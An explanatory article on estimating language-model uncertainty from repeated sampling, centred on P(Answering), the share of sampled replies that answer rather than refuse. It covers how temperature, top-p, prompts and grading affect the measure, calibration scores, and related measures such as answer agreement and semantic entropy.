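# P(Answering) and other uncertainty estimates from repeated sampling of language models

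## Background: sampled answers, refusals and calibration

A large language model is a computer program that continues text partly by chance, so it can give different replies to the same question. Researchers use this variation to estimate how uncertain a model is by asking a question many times and counting how often each kind of reply occurs. One such measure, P(Answering), is the share of tries on which the model gives an answer instead of declining, for example by saying "I don't know".

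Suppose an evaluator asks a model "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Five replies correctly name Michio Sugeno, two name some other engineer, and three decline to answer, so P(Answering) for this question is 0.7. That number might only describe the model's habits, or it might also carry information about correctness. If, over thousands of questions, the model declines most often on the ones it would get wrong, then the frequency of refusal is a rough gauge of confidence that doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

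Real models often answer when they should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", if it knew, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1. P(Answering) would be 1 for both questions, so it would not reflect the uncertainty shown by the disagreement among the answers.

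### How a model draws a reply

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these numbers into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

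Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula. With logits $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the formula leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits and moves probability toward the likeliest tokens, while a higher one evens them out. For an illustration, imagine that only three tokens can open the reply to the question about the award, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

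| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michio" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "John" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "I" (opening "I don't know") | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

With the same logits, the model declines to answer on about one try in sixty at the lowest of these temperatures and nearly one in five at the highest. If a refusal had been the most likely opening, lowering the temperature would have made refusals more frequent. As the temperature approaches zero, the model samples the most likely token at every step, so ten tries give nearly the same reply and P(Answering) approaches 0 or 1. Because refusal frequency depends on temperature as well as the model, reports of it should include the temperature.

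Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, can also eliminate refusals. It keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it to stop very unlikely tokens from leading models into gibberish. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.7 and a p of 0.95 for all their models in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, a study of refusals that uses P(Answering) as a point of comparison. In the three-token example, "Michio" and "John" together hold 95.6% of the probability at that temperature. If temperature is applied before top-p, the refusal, with its 4.4%, would never appear, however many samples the evaluator drew.

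Evaluators can't always choose these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) have no effect on Anthropic's model. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is available.

The true probability of refusal is the sum of the probabilities of every possible reply that declines, and there are too many such replies to list. The first word of a reply may not show whether it will decline, since "I" could begin "I don't know" or "I believe it was Sugeno". If the model writes out its reasoning first, the outcome may be settled hundreds of tokens before the visible reply begins. When sampled once, a model with a 95% chance of declining will usually refuse, but a model with a 5% chance sometimes will too, and the text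 looks the same. Pan and colleagues make this point about standard factual tests, which collect one reply per question and so don't measure the refusal probability. Repeated sampling can estimate it.

### SimpleQA and its three grades

To count refusals, an evaluator needs questions and a rule for what counts as refusing. Much of the work on refusal frequency takes both from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One annotator wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and the question was kept only if their answers agreed. The question's writer also had to show that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so the set leans toward obscure facts. A third annotator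 checked 1,000 questions, and from this check Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have problems, such as ambiguity or conflicting sources.

A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

- Correct: the reply fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
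- Not attempted: the reply does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

The grade "not attempted" stands for refusal, also called abstention, but it covers more than "I don't know". If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "around 100,000" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. The grade also doesn't record why a model declined. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), traces refusals to three sources: the question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Short questions with one checkable answer remove most reasons for refusal other than missing knowledge, though perhaps not all.

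P(Answering) depends on which replies the grader counts as attempts, and some replies are hard to classify. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the test with 1,000 questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the grader grade the same replies ten times each at a temperature of 2, then read the ones on which its verdicts differed. Some of the difficult cases were soft refusals. For example, when asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show never gives an exact number but that it was clearly a long time. Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to settle such cases. They also changed the grade for a reply that lists several candidate answers, including the right one, without committing to any, from incorrect to not attempted. An evaluator who switches to the revised instructions will therefore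 record more refusals from the same replies.

### Why the refusal rate is not enough

With one reply to each question, an evaluator can estimate a model's overall refusal rate quite well, but the rate doesn't show whether the model refused the right questions. A model with a 50% refusal rate might always decline half of the questions and never decline the others, or it might decline each question half the time. Even if it always declines the same half, those could be the questions it would have answered correctly.

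Refusal rates also shift with the wording of the request. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that when it gave models the 1,000 questions on their own, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then added a short instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Across the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction contained no facts about the world but made the models more willing to answer, so a model's refusal rate may reflect little more than that willingness.

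Accuracy on attempted questions does not show how well a model chooses which questions to attempt, because it also depends on how much the model knows. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about equally often, 64.5% and 66.1% of the time, but that Opus was right on 54.1% of its attempts and Sonnet on only 36.9%. Opus may have chosen its questions better, or it may have known more. Figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, are also ambiguous. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. If gpt-5-thinking-mini would also have got about 24% right by answering everything, then declining 52% at random would have left it with less than 12% right.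 Since it got 22% right, its refusals would, on that assumption, have fallen mostly on questions it would have missed. But a model able to get 46% right by answering everything could also reach 22% by declining at random.

If a model must answer the questions it has refused, its forced answers show whether it would have got them wrong. Pan and colleagues use such answers to compute a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode both refused 71% of SimpleQA, and GLM was slightly more accurate on the questions it attempted (17% against 14%). Yet GLM's index was 0.15 and Qwen's was 0.34, with confidence intervals that do not overlap, a difference that could not have been predicted from their refusal rates or their accuracy on attempted questions.

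### Calibration and discrimination

P(Answering) can be judged as a measure of confidence by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher values to cases that turn out right than to cases that turn out wrong, regardless of the values themselves.

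A forecaster can be well calibrated without ranking days correctly by their chance of rain, and can also rank them correctly without being calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast, but she doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her colleague announces 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one. He is badly calibrated, because it never rains when he says 80%, but he ranks every wet day above every dry one, so anyone who has followed his forecasts for a month can use them to tell whether it will rain.

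Calibration and discrimination can also improve by different amounts in language models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models at the AI company Anthropic to judge whether their own answers were true. Showing a model more worked examples beforehand mainly improved its calibration, and did much less for its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For refusals, what a user can do with an uncertainty estimate depends on which of these properties it has. Good discrimination is enough to pick out the shakiest tenth of a model's answers for a human checker, but a user who wants to act only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right needs calibration as well.

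Calibration is usually easiest to judge from a reliability diagram, which shows confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The evaluator sorts the questions into bins of similar confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If the top bin holds 200 questions with an average confidence of 0.95, and the model gets 140 of them right, the point lands at 0.70, well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for networks that classify images. A small network of an older design stayed close to the diagonal, while a much deeper one was more accurate but worse calibrated, falling clearly below the diagonal.

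The diagram doesn't show how many questions each point represents, as Guo and colleagues note, so a bin with three questions looks as reliable as one with three thousand. They used bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues instead put the same number of predictions in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins but makes some much wider than others. Repeated sampling also limits where the points can fall, because ten samples allow only eleven possible estimates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

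### Estimates and the scores that judge them

P(Answering) is an estimate that assigns a number to each question, such as the 0.7 for the award. Stated confidence, the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is, is also an estimate. Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, which are often discussed alongside P(Answering), are scores. Each summarizes in a single number how good a set of estimates is, given a record of which answers were right. ECE summarizes the gaps in a reliability diagram, the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and AUROC, a third common score, measures only discrimination.

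P(Answering) is an uncertainty estimate and the Brier score is a measure of how good such estimates are, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is better. The Brier score can instead be used to compare P(Answering) with stated confidence on the same questions. Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison for Qwen3-32B, computing ECE and AUROC for P(Answering) and for two estimates from trained predictors.

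Any such comparison requires judging the model right or wrong on every question, which is difficult when the model refuses to answer. When P(Answering) is close to zero, almost none of the sampled responses contain an answer to grade.

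## How P(Answering) is defined and computed

Pan and colleagues defined P(Answering) in October 2025, in a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026. For each question they drew 100 replies at a temperature of 1, counted the refusals, and subtracted the share of refusals from 1. If S is the number of replies to a question and R the number of refusals among them, the estimate is

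$$\widehat{P}(\text{Answering}) = 1 - \frac{R}{S}$$

The hat marks this as an estimate of the model's true probability of answering with a given prompt and given settings. An evaluator computes the estimate in four steps:

1. Write a prompt that lets the model decline, and use the same wording for every question.
2. Choose the temperature, top-p, maximum reply length and any reasoning settings. Send the prompt S times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that no reply influences the next.
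3. Grade each reply as an answer or a refusal. With SimpleQA's grades, "correct" and "incorrect" both count as answers, and "not attempted" counts as a refusal.
4. Count the refusals to each question separately and apply the formula.

Three imaginary questions with 100 replies each illustrate the calculation. On the first, the grader marks 97 replies correct and 3 incorrect. All 100 count as answers, so the estimate of P(Answering) is 1.00. On the second, it marks 41 correct, 21 incorrect and 38 not attempted, which gives 62 answers and an estimate of 0.62. On the third, it marks 1 correct, 2 incorrect and 97 not attempted, for an estimate of 0.03. The model might still refuse the first question occasionally, because 100 replies can miss a rare refusal.

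### Where the measure comes from

Pan and colleagues credit this method to the SimpleQA paper, but that paper describes a different one. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and counted how often the most frequent answer recurred. They did not count refusals, and their prompt was poorly suited to doing so because it asked for the model's "best guess" and a confidence score and offered no way to decline.

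The name P(Answering) does not appear in the SimpleQA paper either. It resembles P(True) and P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced as estimates of the probability that a model's answer is true and the probability that the model knows the answer. In another passage, Pan and colleagues accurately describe the SimpleQA procedure as voting across samples. P(Answering) uses the same temperature and number of samples as that procedure, but anyone who uses the refusal count should cite Pan and colleagues for it.

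### What the prompt permits

The prompts in Pan and colleagues' study open with ten worked examples. The prompts tell the model to put its final answer between a pair of tags, or to put the word UNANSWERED there if it declines. The researchers wrote four versions for the runs in which models could decline. The most cautious version tells the model to prefer UNANSWERED to the risk of a wrong answer, and six of its ten examples end in UNANSWERED. The least cautious version has no examples that end in UNANSWERED, but it still tells the model to answer only if it is confident.

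The examples encourage refusal without teaching the model which questions are hard. One asks what year Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa. The example reply is UNANSWERED in the most cautious prompt and 2008 in a prompt that forbids refusals.

Moon (2026) tried a much shorter prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a study of whether open models follow stated rules about when to decline. The prompt was a single added line telling the model to say "I don't know" if it does not know. Differences in wording this small can change refusal rates a lot, so a P(Answering) of 0.62 applies only to a particular combination of question, model and prompt. With the prompt that forbids refusals, almost every question would score close to 1. Pan and colleagues do not specify which of their four prompts they used for the 100 samples, so someone repeating the measurement from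 the paper would have to guess.

### Temperature and top-p

Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit draws replies according to the model's own probabilities, so the share of replies that are answers estimates the model's probability of answering. Pan and colleagues' main runs used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which alter those probabilities, so the share estimates the probability of answering under those settings instead.

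If one token determines whether the model answers or declines, dividing the logits by the temperature T raises the odds of answering to the power 1/T. At T = 0.7, the exponent is about 1.43, so odds of 4 to 1 become 7.2 to 1, and the probability of answering rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then removes the less likely option if the other has at least 95% of the probability.

| P(Answering) at T = 1 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 0.7 with top-p 0.95 |
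|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |

Under the settings in the last column, an evaluator could not distinguish a question that the model declines one time in ten from one that it never declines. Real refusals rarely depend on a single token, especially if the model reasons first, so the actual shift could be larger, smaller, or in the opposite direction.

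Pan and colleagues state the temperature for P(Answering) but not the top-p. They used 0.95 unless they stated otherwise, so they may have used it here too. In the one-token case, a top-p of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 would exclude any refusal whose probability is 5% or less. An evaluator who wants the model's own probabilities should explicitly set top-p to 1.

Moon measured how much a temperature near zero can hide variation in whether a model answers. Four open models each got 100 questions, with an instruction to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%. Each model replied to each question once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and five times at a temperature of 1. One model, OLMo 3, abstained at similar rates overall, 69% with greedy decoding and 66% with sampling, but its five sampled replies agreed on whether to answer for only 45% of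 the questions. Greedy decoding would have given each of the other questions a P(Answering) of exactly 0 or 1. The other three models abstained much less often, and their samples agreed on 67% to 82% of the questions.

Both choices of settings are valid. An evaluator who wants to know how a deployed chatbot behaves should sample with the chatbot's own settings, but the resulting estimates are not comparable with those made at a temperature of 1.

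### Reasoning on or off

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and some let the user turn this off. Pan and colleagues turned reasoning off in Qwen3 by adding a short command to the prompt. Qwen3-32B declined 68% of SimpleQA's questions with reasoning off and 71% with it on. Although these overall rates are close, responses to individual questions could still change greatly, because reasoning might help a model recall a name for one question and lead it to decline instead of guessing on another.

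When reasoning is on, each sample needs its own reasoning text. For example, if a plausible name appears in 60% of a model's reasoning texts, and the model always answers after those texts but only 5% of the time after the others, its P(Answering) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. An evaluator who saved one reasoning text and resampled only the final reply would get an estimate of 1 or about 0.05, depending on whether that text contained a name.

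A reasoning model can also reach the token limit before it answers or refuses. Moon gave OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, up to 4,096 tokens per reply and coded unfinished replies as abstentions. With no rule about abstaining in the prompt, the model abstained on 21% of 100 questions by this count, including 18% where the reply was unfinished. Counting unfinished replies as refusals would therefore mostly measure the effect of the token limit. Dropping them is better, but could still skew the estimate if the model reasons longest when it is about to decline. Raising the limit until nearly every reply finishes avoids the problem.

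### When the provider controls the settings

Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can set the temperature and top-p freely, but the large commercial providers now allow less control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. According to Anthropic, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepts temperature or top-p but not both, so an evaluator could not reproduce the combination of temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 on that model either.

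Google is also moving away from letting users set the temperature. Google Cloud's documentation page *adjust parameter values* lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 for Gemini models, with a default of 1. But the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reported in July 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting, according to Google's newer guide, and that later generations will reject requests that include it.

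Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models allow only the default temperature of 1, but a user in the developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found by testing that gpt-5-chat-latest accepts other values. Some later models in the series let users set the temperature only when reasoning is turned off.

An ignored temperature setting is more dangerous than a rejected one because the request still succeeds, so the evaluator may report a temperature that was never applied. This can happen with Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Evaluators can check quickly by asking a few questions 20 times each at a temperature of 0 and 20 times each at 1. If the setting works, the replies at 0 should be nearly identical, though Google Cloud notes that a little variation can remain. If the replies vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting probably has no effect.

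When a provider fixes the temperature, an evaluator can still estimate P(Answering) at the provider's settings by sampling repeatedly and counting refusals. If the provider states that the temperature is 1, as OpenAI does for some GPT-5 models, the estimate uses the temperature in the definition. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, the estimate still describes what users will see, but a difference between two companies' models could come from their temperatures. An evaluator can't use refusal counts at one temperature to calculate P(Answering) at another, because the simple rule about odds holds only when a single token determines whether the model answers.

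Evaluators also can't always turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Fable 5.2 always has reasoning on, and prompting it to answer without deliberating doesn't stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. Effort, a five-level setting, controls how deeply the model reasons. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone comparing the two models' refusals should set effort explicitly.

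Fable 5.2 also runs behind safety classifiers, which can decline a request and return a special code. Developers can have another model retry declined requests automatically. An evaluator measuring P(Answering) should leave these retries off, because they would mix two models' replies, and should record the classifiers' refusals separately from the model's own.

### Telling refusals from answers

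Searching for a fixed string is the way to detect a refusal that takes the least compute. Pan and colleagues first looked for the word UNANSWERED between the answer tags and counted every match as a refusal. They then had GPT-4o-mini grade the remaining replies with SimpleQA's three grades, which catches refusals in the model's own words.

String matching is much less accurate when the prompt doesn't prescribe a string. Moon compared a grading model, Qwen3-30B, with a rule that looks for phrases such as "not sure" or "unable to answer" in a reply's first sentence. On 240 random replies, the grading model agreed with hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time and the rule 83.8%, though some of the rule's errors were in judging whether an answer was correct.

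The results for refusals alone support the same conclusion. Across 12 versions of four open models, the grading model classified 12.7% of replies as refusals with a listed phrase in the first sentence and another 7.7% as refusals without one. By that count, the rule missed more than a third of the refusals. It also wrongly counted as refusals the 1.6% of replies that contained a listed phrase at the start but went on to give an answer. When Moon told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rule and the grading model disagreed on just 0.4% of replies. If the evaluator can choose the prompt, prescribing a refusal string removes most of the difficulty of detecting refusals.

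A grading model still needs a policy for hedged and partial replies. The instructions that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA's grader include examples for a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha:

| Reply, in paraphrase | SimpleQA grade | Counts toward P(Answering) as |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct | Answer |
| One may be named James, but please check | Incorrect | Answer |
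| Malia | Incorrect | Answer |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | Refusal |
| I can't answer without searching the web, but he has two children | Not attempted | Refusal |
| I don't know their exact names, but he has three children | Incorrect | Answer |

Most of these make sense for P(Answering). A hedged guess is still an attempt to answer, and a model that gives half an answer and admits the other half is missing has declined to give a full one. The last two rows are a problem. Both replies decline to give the names, but the second counts as an answer because it also misstates the number of children. That is reasonable in a test of factual accuracy, but P(Answering) should not depend on whether a remark made while declining is true.

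An evaluator can avoid this by separately asking the grader, without showing it the reference answer, whether the reply commits to a specific answer. The evaluator can then use the SimpleQA grade only to judge whether the answers are correct. Whichever rule the evaluator picks has to apply to every question and every model in a comparison.

A grader that samples its verdicts can also be inconsistent, grading identical replies differently. Identical replies are common when a model is asked the same question 100 times. Moon graded each distinct reply to a question once and took the grader's most probable verdict, which prevents this inconsistency and saves work.

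### Correcting for grader errors

Even a good grader makes some mistakes, and they bias P(Answering) in a predictable direction. Let p be the true probability of answering, a the share of answers that the grader recognises as answers, and b the share of refusals that it mistakes for answers. The expected share of replies graded as answers, q, is

$$q = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose the grader recognises 98% of answers and mistakes 5% of refusals for answers. For a question that the model answers 30% of the time, the observed rate will be 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.329 on average, about three points too high. Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

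$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.329-0.05}{0.98-0.05} = 0.30$$

With these error rates, the grader overstates P(Answering) for questions that the model usually declines and understates it for those that the model nearly always answers. Applied to the three questions from the beginning, the correction gives:

| Graded as answers | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
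| 62 of 100 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 of 100 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Two of the corrected values fall outside the range 0 to 1 because the grader's errors, like the replies themselves, vary by chance from one set of 100 to the next. The usual remedy is to replace such values with 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Apart from this replacement, the correction applies the same linear function to every question's estimate, so it can improve calibration but does not change the order of the estimates.

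The error rates a and b have to come from replies graded by hand. Wei and colleagues read 100 correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not-attempted replies and disagreed with their grader on only two. But if they chose the replies by the grader's verdicts, their check measures how often a "not attempted" verdict is right, whereas the correction requires the share of actual refusals that the grader marks "not attempted". These two rates can differ widely when refusals are rare, since a grader could miss half the refusals and still be right about every one it reports.

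The correction is unreliable when the grader misses most refusals. In Moon's study, the final version of OLMo 2 declined 4.7% of the time according to the grading model, but a listed refusal phrase appeared in the first sentence of only 0.2% of its replies. If the grading model was right, the phrase rule counted about 96% of this model's refusals as answers. With a near 1 and b at 0.96, the correction divides by about 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 24 points in the corrected rate.

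The formula also assumes that the grader errs equally often on every question. If a model tends to add the same false remark whenever it declines a particular question, a grader following SimpleQA's instructions would count all of those refusals as answers. The estimate for that question would be close to 1 when the true value is close to 0, and correcting for average error rates would not fix it. Reading a few replies to each question with a surprising estimate will probably reveal such cases.

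## What else repeated samples can measure

P(Answering) measures how often a model gives an answer, without comparing the answers. Answer agreement and semantic entropy compare them to measure whether the model gives the same answer each time. An evaluator who has the correct answers can also use the samples to estimate how often the model gets a question right.

### Answer agreement and semantic entropy

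Answer agreement, or self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. If an evaluator draws S replies to a question, and $n_k$ of them give answer $k$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\max_k n_k}{S}$$

In the example of the Rosenblatt Award, five of ten replies name Sugeno, two name another engineer and three decline, so agreement is 0.5.

Agreement depends only on the size of the largest group. It would still be 0.5 if the other five replies named five different people. Semantic entropy reflects the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it by sampling several replies, sorting them into groups with the same meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups:

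$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. The entropy is zero when all replies mean the same thing and reaches its maximum of $\ln S$ when all $S$ replies differ in meaning.

Two replies belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as replies to a question about France's capital. A language model compares each new reply with one member of every existing group, and a reply that matches none starts a new group. This grouping can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The grouping step separated them, so the model appeared uncertain even though the answers were compatible.

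There are two ways to obtain $p_c$. The full version adjusts the model's probability for each sampled reply to account for length, adds up the results within each group, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The discrete version uses the share of sampled replies that fall in the group. It works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. All the entropies calculated below use the discrete version.

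Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, convert semantic entropy (SE), which is not a probability, into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula $\exp(-SE)$. This confidence is 1/2 when the samples split evenly between two answers and 1/10 when they split evenly among ten.

### Four test questions

Four invented questions, with ten replies each, show what the measures can detect:

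| Ten replies | P(Answering) | Answer agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right: the same correct answer every time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Scattered: ten different answers | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Half refused: five refusals, five identical answers (refusals dropped) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Half refused (refusing counted as an answer) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Steady and wrong: the same wrong answer every time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

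P(Answering) identifies the half-refused question but gives the other three the same value, so it can't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that makes up a new answer every time. Agreement and entropy easily distinguish those two cases, but none of the three measures can tell a consistently right answer from a consistently wrong one.

Agreement and entropy for the half-refused question depend on how the evaluator treats refusals. If the evaluator drops them, the question gets the same values as the two steady ones, and neither measure reflects the refusals. If the evaluator counts refusing as an answer, the values match those of a question on which the model splits evenly between two names.

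The definition of agreement above is a compromise, because refusals count toward the total but can't be the most frequent answer. For the half-refused question, this also gives 0.5. The treatments give different results when most samples are refusals. Suppose a model declines seven times and gives the same answer three times. Agreement is 1.0 if refusals are dropped, 0.3 under the definition above, and 0.7 if refusing counts as an answer. The 0.7 measures how consistently the model declines, not its confidence in the answer.

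No such compromise is possible with entropy, because its probabilities have to sum to 1. If refusing counts as an answer, seven refusals and three identical answers have an entropy of 0.61, the same as three refusals and seven identical answers. A question that the model always declines has an entropy of zero, as if the model were certain. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure would probably treat refusals this way if nobody removed them, since it would tend to group "I don't know" with "I'm not sure".

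An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting P(Answering) and the agreement among the answers as separate numbers. If R of the S replies are refusals, the two multiply to give agreement as defined above:

$$\frac{\max_k n_k}{S} = \frac{S-R}{S} \times \frac{\max_k n_k}{S-R}$$

For the award question this is 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. Entropy can be split in a similar way. Writing P for P(Answering), the entropy with refusing counted as an answer is

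$$SE_{\text{all}} = \big[-P\ln P-(1-P)\ln(1-P)\big] + P \times SE_{\text{answers}}$$

The part in brackets measures uncertainty about whether the model will answer, and the rest measures disagreement among its answers. If both wrong replies to the award question name the same engineer, the entropy is 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 1.03. More than half of it comes from uncertainty about whether the model will answer.

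Agreement among the answers means little when there are few of them. If nine of ten replies are refusals, agreement is perfect only because one answer remains.

### How well agreement tracks accuracy

The 2024 SimpleQA paper included an early test of whether agreement among a model's answers tracks accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped the replies by string match, so only identically worded answers counted as the same. They sorted the questions into 30 equal-sized bins by the frequency of the most common answer, and compared that frequency with accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model they tested. OpenAI's o1-preview was the best calibrated, with accuracy roughly equal to frequency, and the larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

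All of these models are now outdated, and string matching may have made some of them look better calibrated than they were. If half of a model's replies are "Sugeno" and half are "Michio Sugeno", string matching gives a frequency of 0.5 instead of 1. Splitting answers like this shifts points to the left on the diagram, which brings an overconfident model's points closer to the diagonal.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published a year before SimpleQA, compared agreement with other estimates of confidence, using Google's model PaLM. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled ten more at a temperature of 0.5. Their main measure, repetition, is the share of the ten that match the greedy answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It is usually close to answer agreement, but the two can differ because the greedy answer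 may not be the most frequent one.

They tested repetition against three alternatives. Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Diversity is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples, so ten identical answers score 0.9 and ten different ones score 0. For self-verification, the model reads its sampled answers and judges whether the greedy one is true. The results below cover three question sets: Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches; TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions; and AmbigQA, which contains searches that human raters found ambiguous. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better.

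| Measure | Natural Questions, unambiguous: AUROC / ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC / ECE | AmbigQA: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.830 / 0.103 | 0.844 / 0.052 | 0.821 / 0.120 |
| Diversity | 0.814 / 0.152 | 0.829 / 0.080 | 0.767 / 0.114 |
| Likelihood | 0.843 / 0.141 | 0.826 / 0.205 | 0.731 / 0.316 |
| Self-verification | 0.712 / 0.242 | 0.740 / 0.199 | not tested |

Repetition was better calibrated than likelihood on all three sets, and its advantage was largest on the ambiguous questions. By answering only the questions with the highest repetition scores, PaLM could answer 26.2% of AmbigQA with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 17.4% using likelihood. On the unambiguous searches, repetition and likelihood were nearly equal, at 45.4% and 44.2%, while self-verification reached only 9.0%.

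Part of the gap on ambiguous questions may come from the design of the test. PaLM first wrote out an interpretation of the question and then answered it. For example, it turned "Where does the new fallout game take place?" into a question about *Fallout 76*. Repetition compared only the final answers, whereas the likelihood also covered the interpretation. Cole and colleagues note that interpretations are sometimes long, which makes likelihoods harder to compare.

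The results also changed when Cole and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions and so closer to a modern chatbot. On unambiguous searches, likelihood beat repetition on both AUROC (0.833 against 0.797) and ECE (0.098 against 0.137). On AmbigQA, repetition still did much better, with an ECE of 0.137 against 0.356. The evidence for repetition is therefore strongest for questions that can be read in several ways. They also tried letting the model reply "unknown" and found that this was not an effective way to choose which questions to answer. This is evidence against using refusals as a signal of uncertainty, but only for a model built before chatbots had much training in when to decline.

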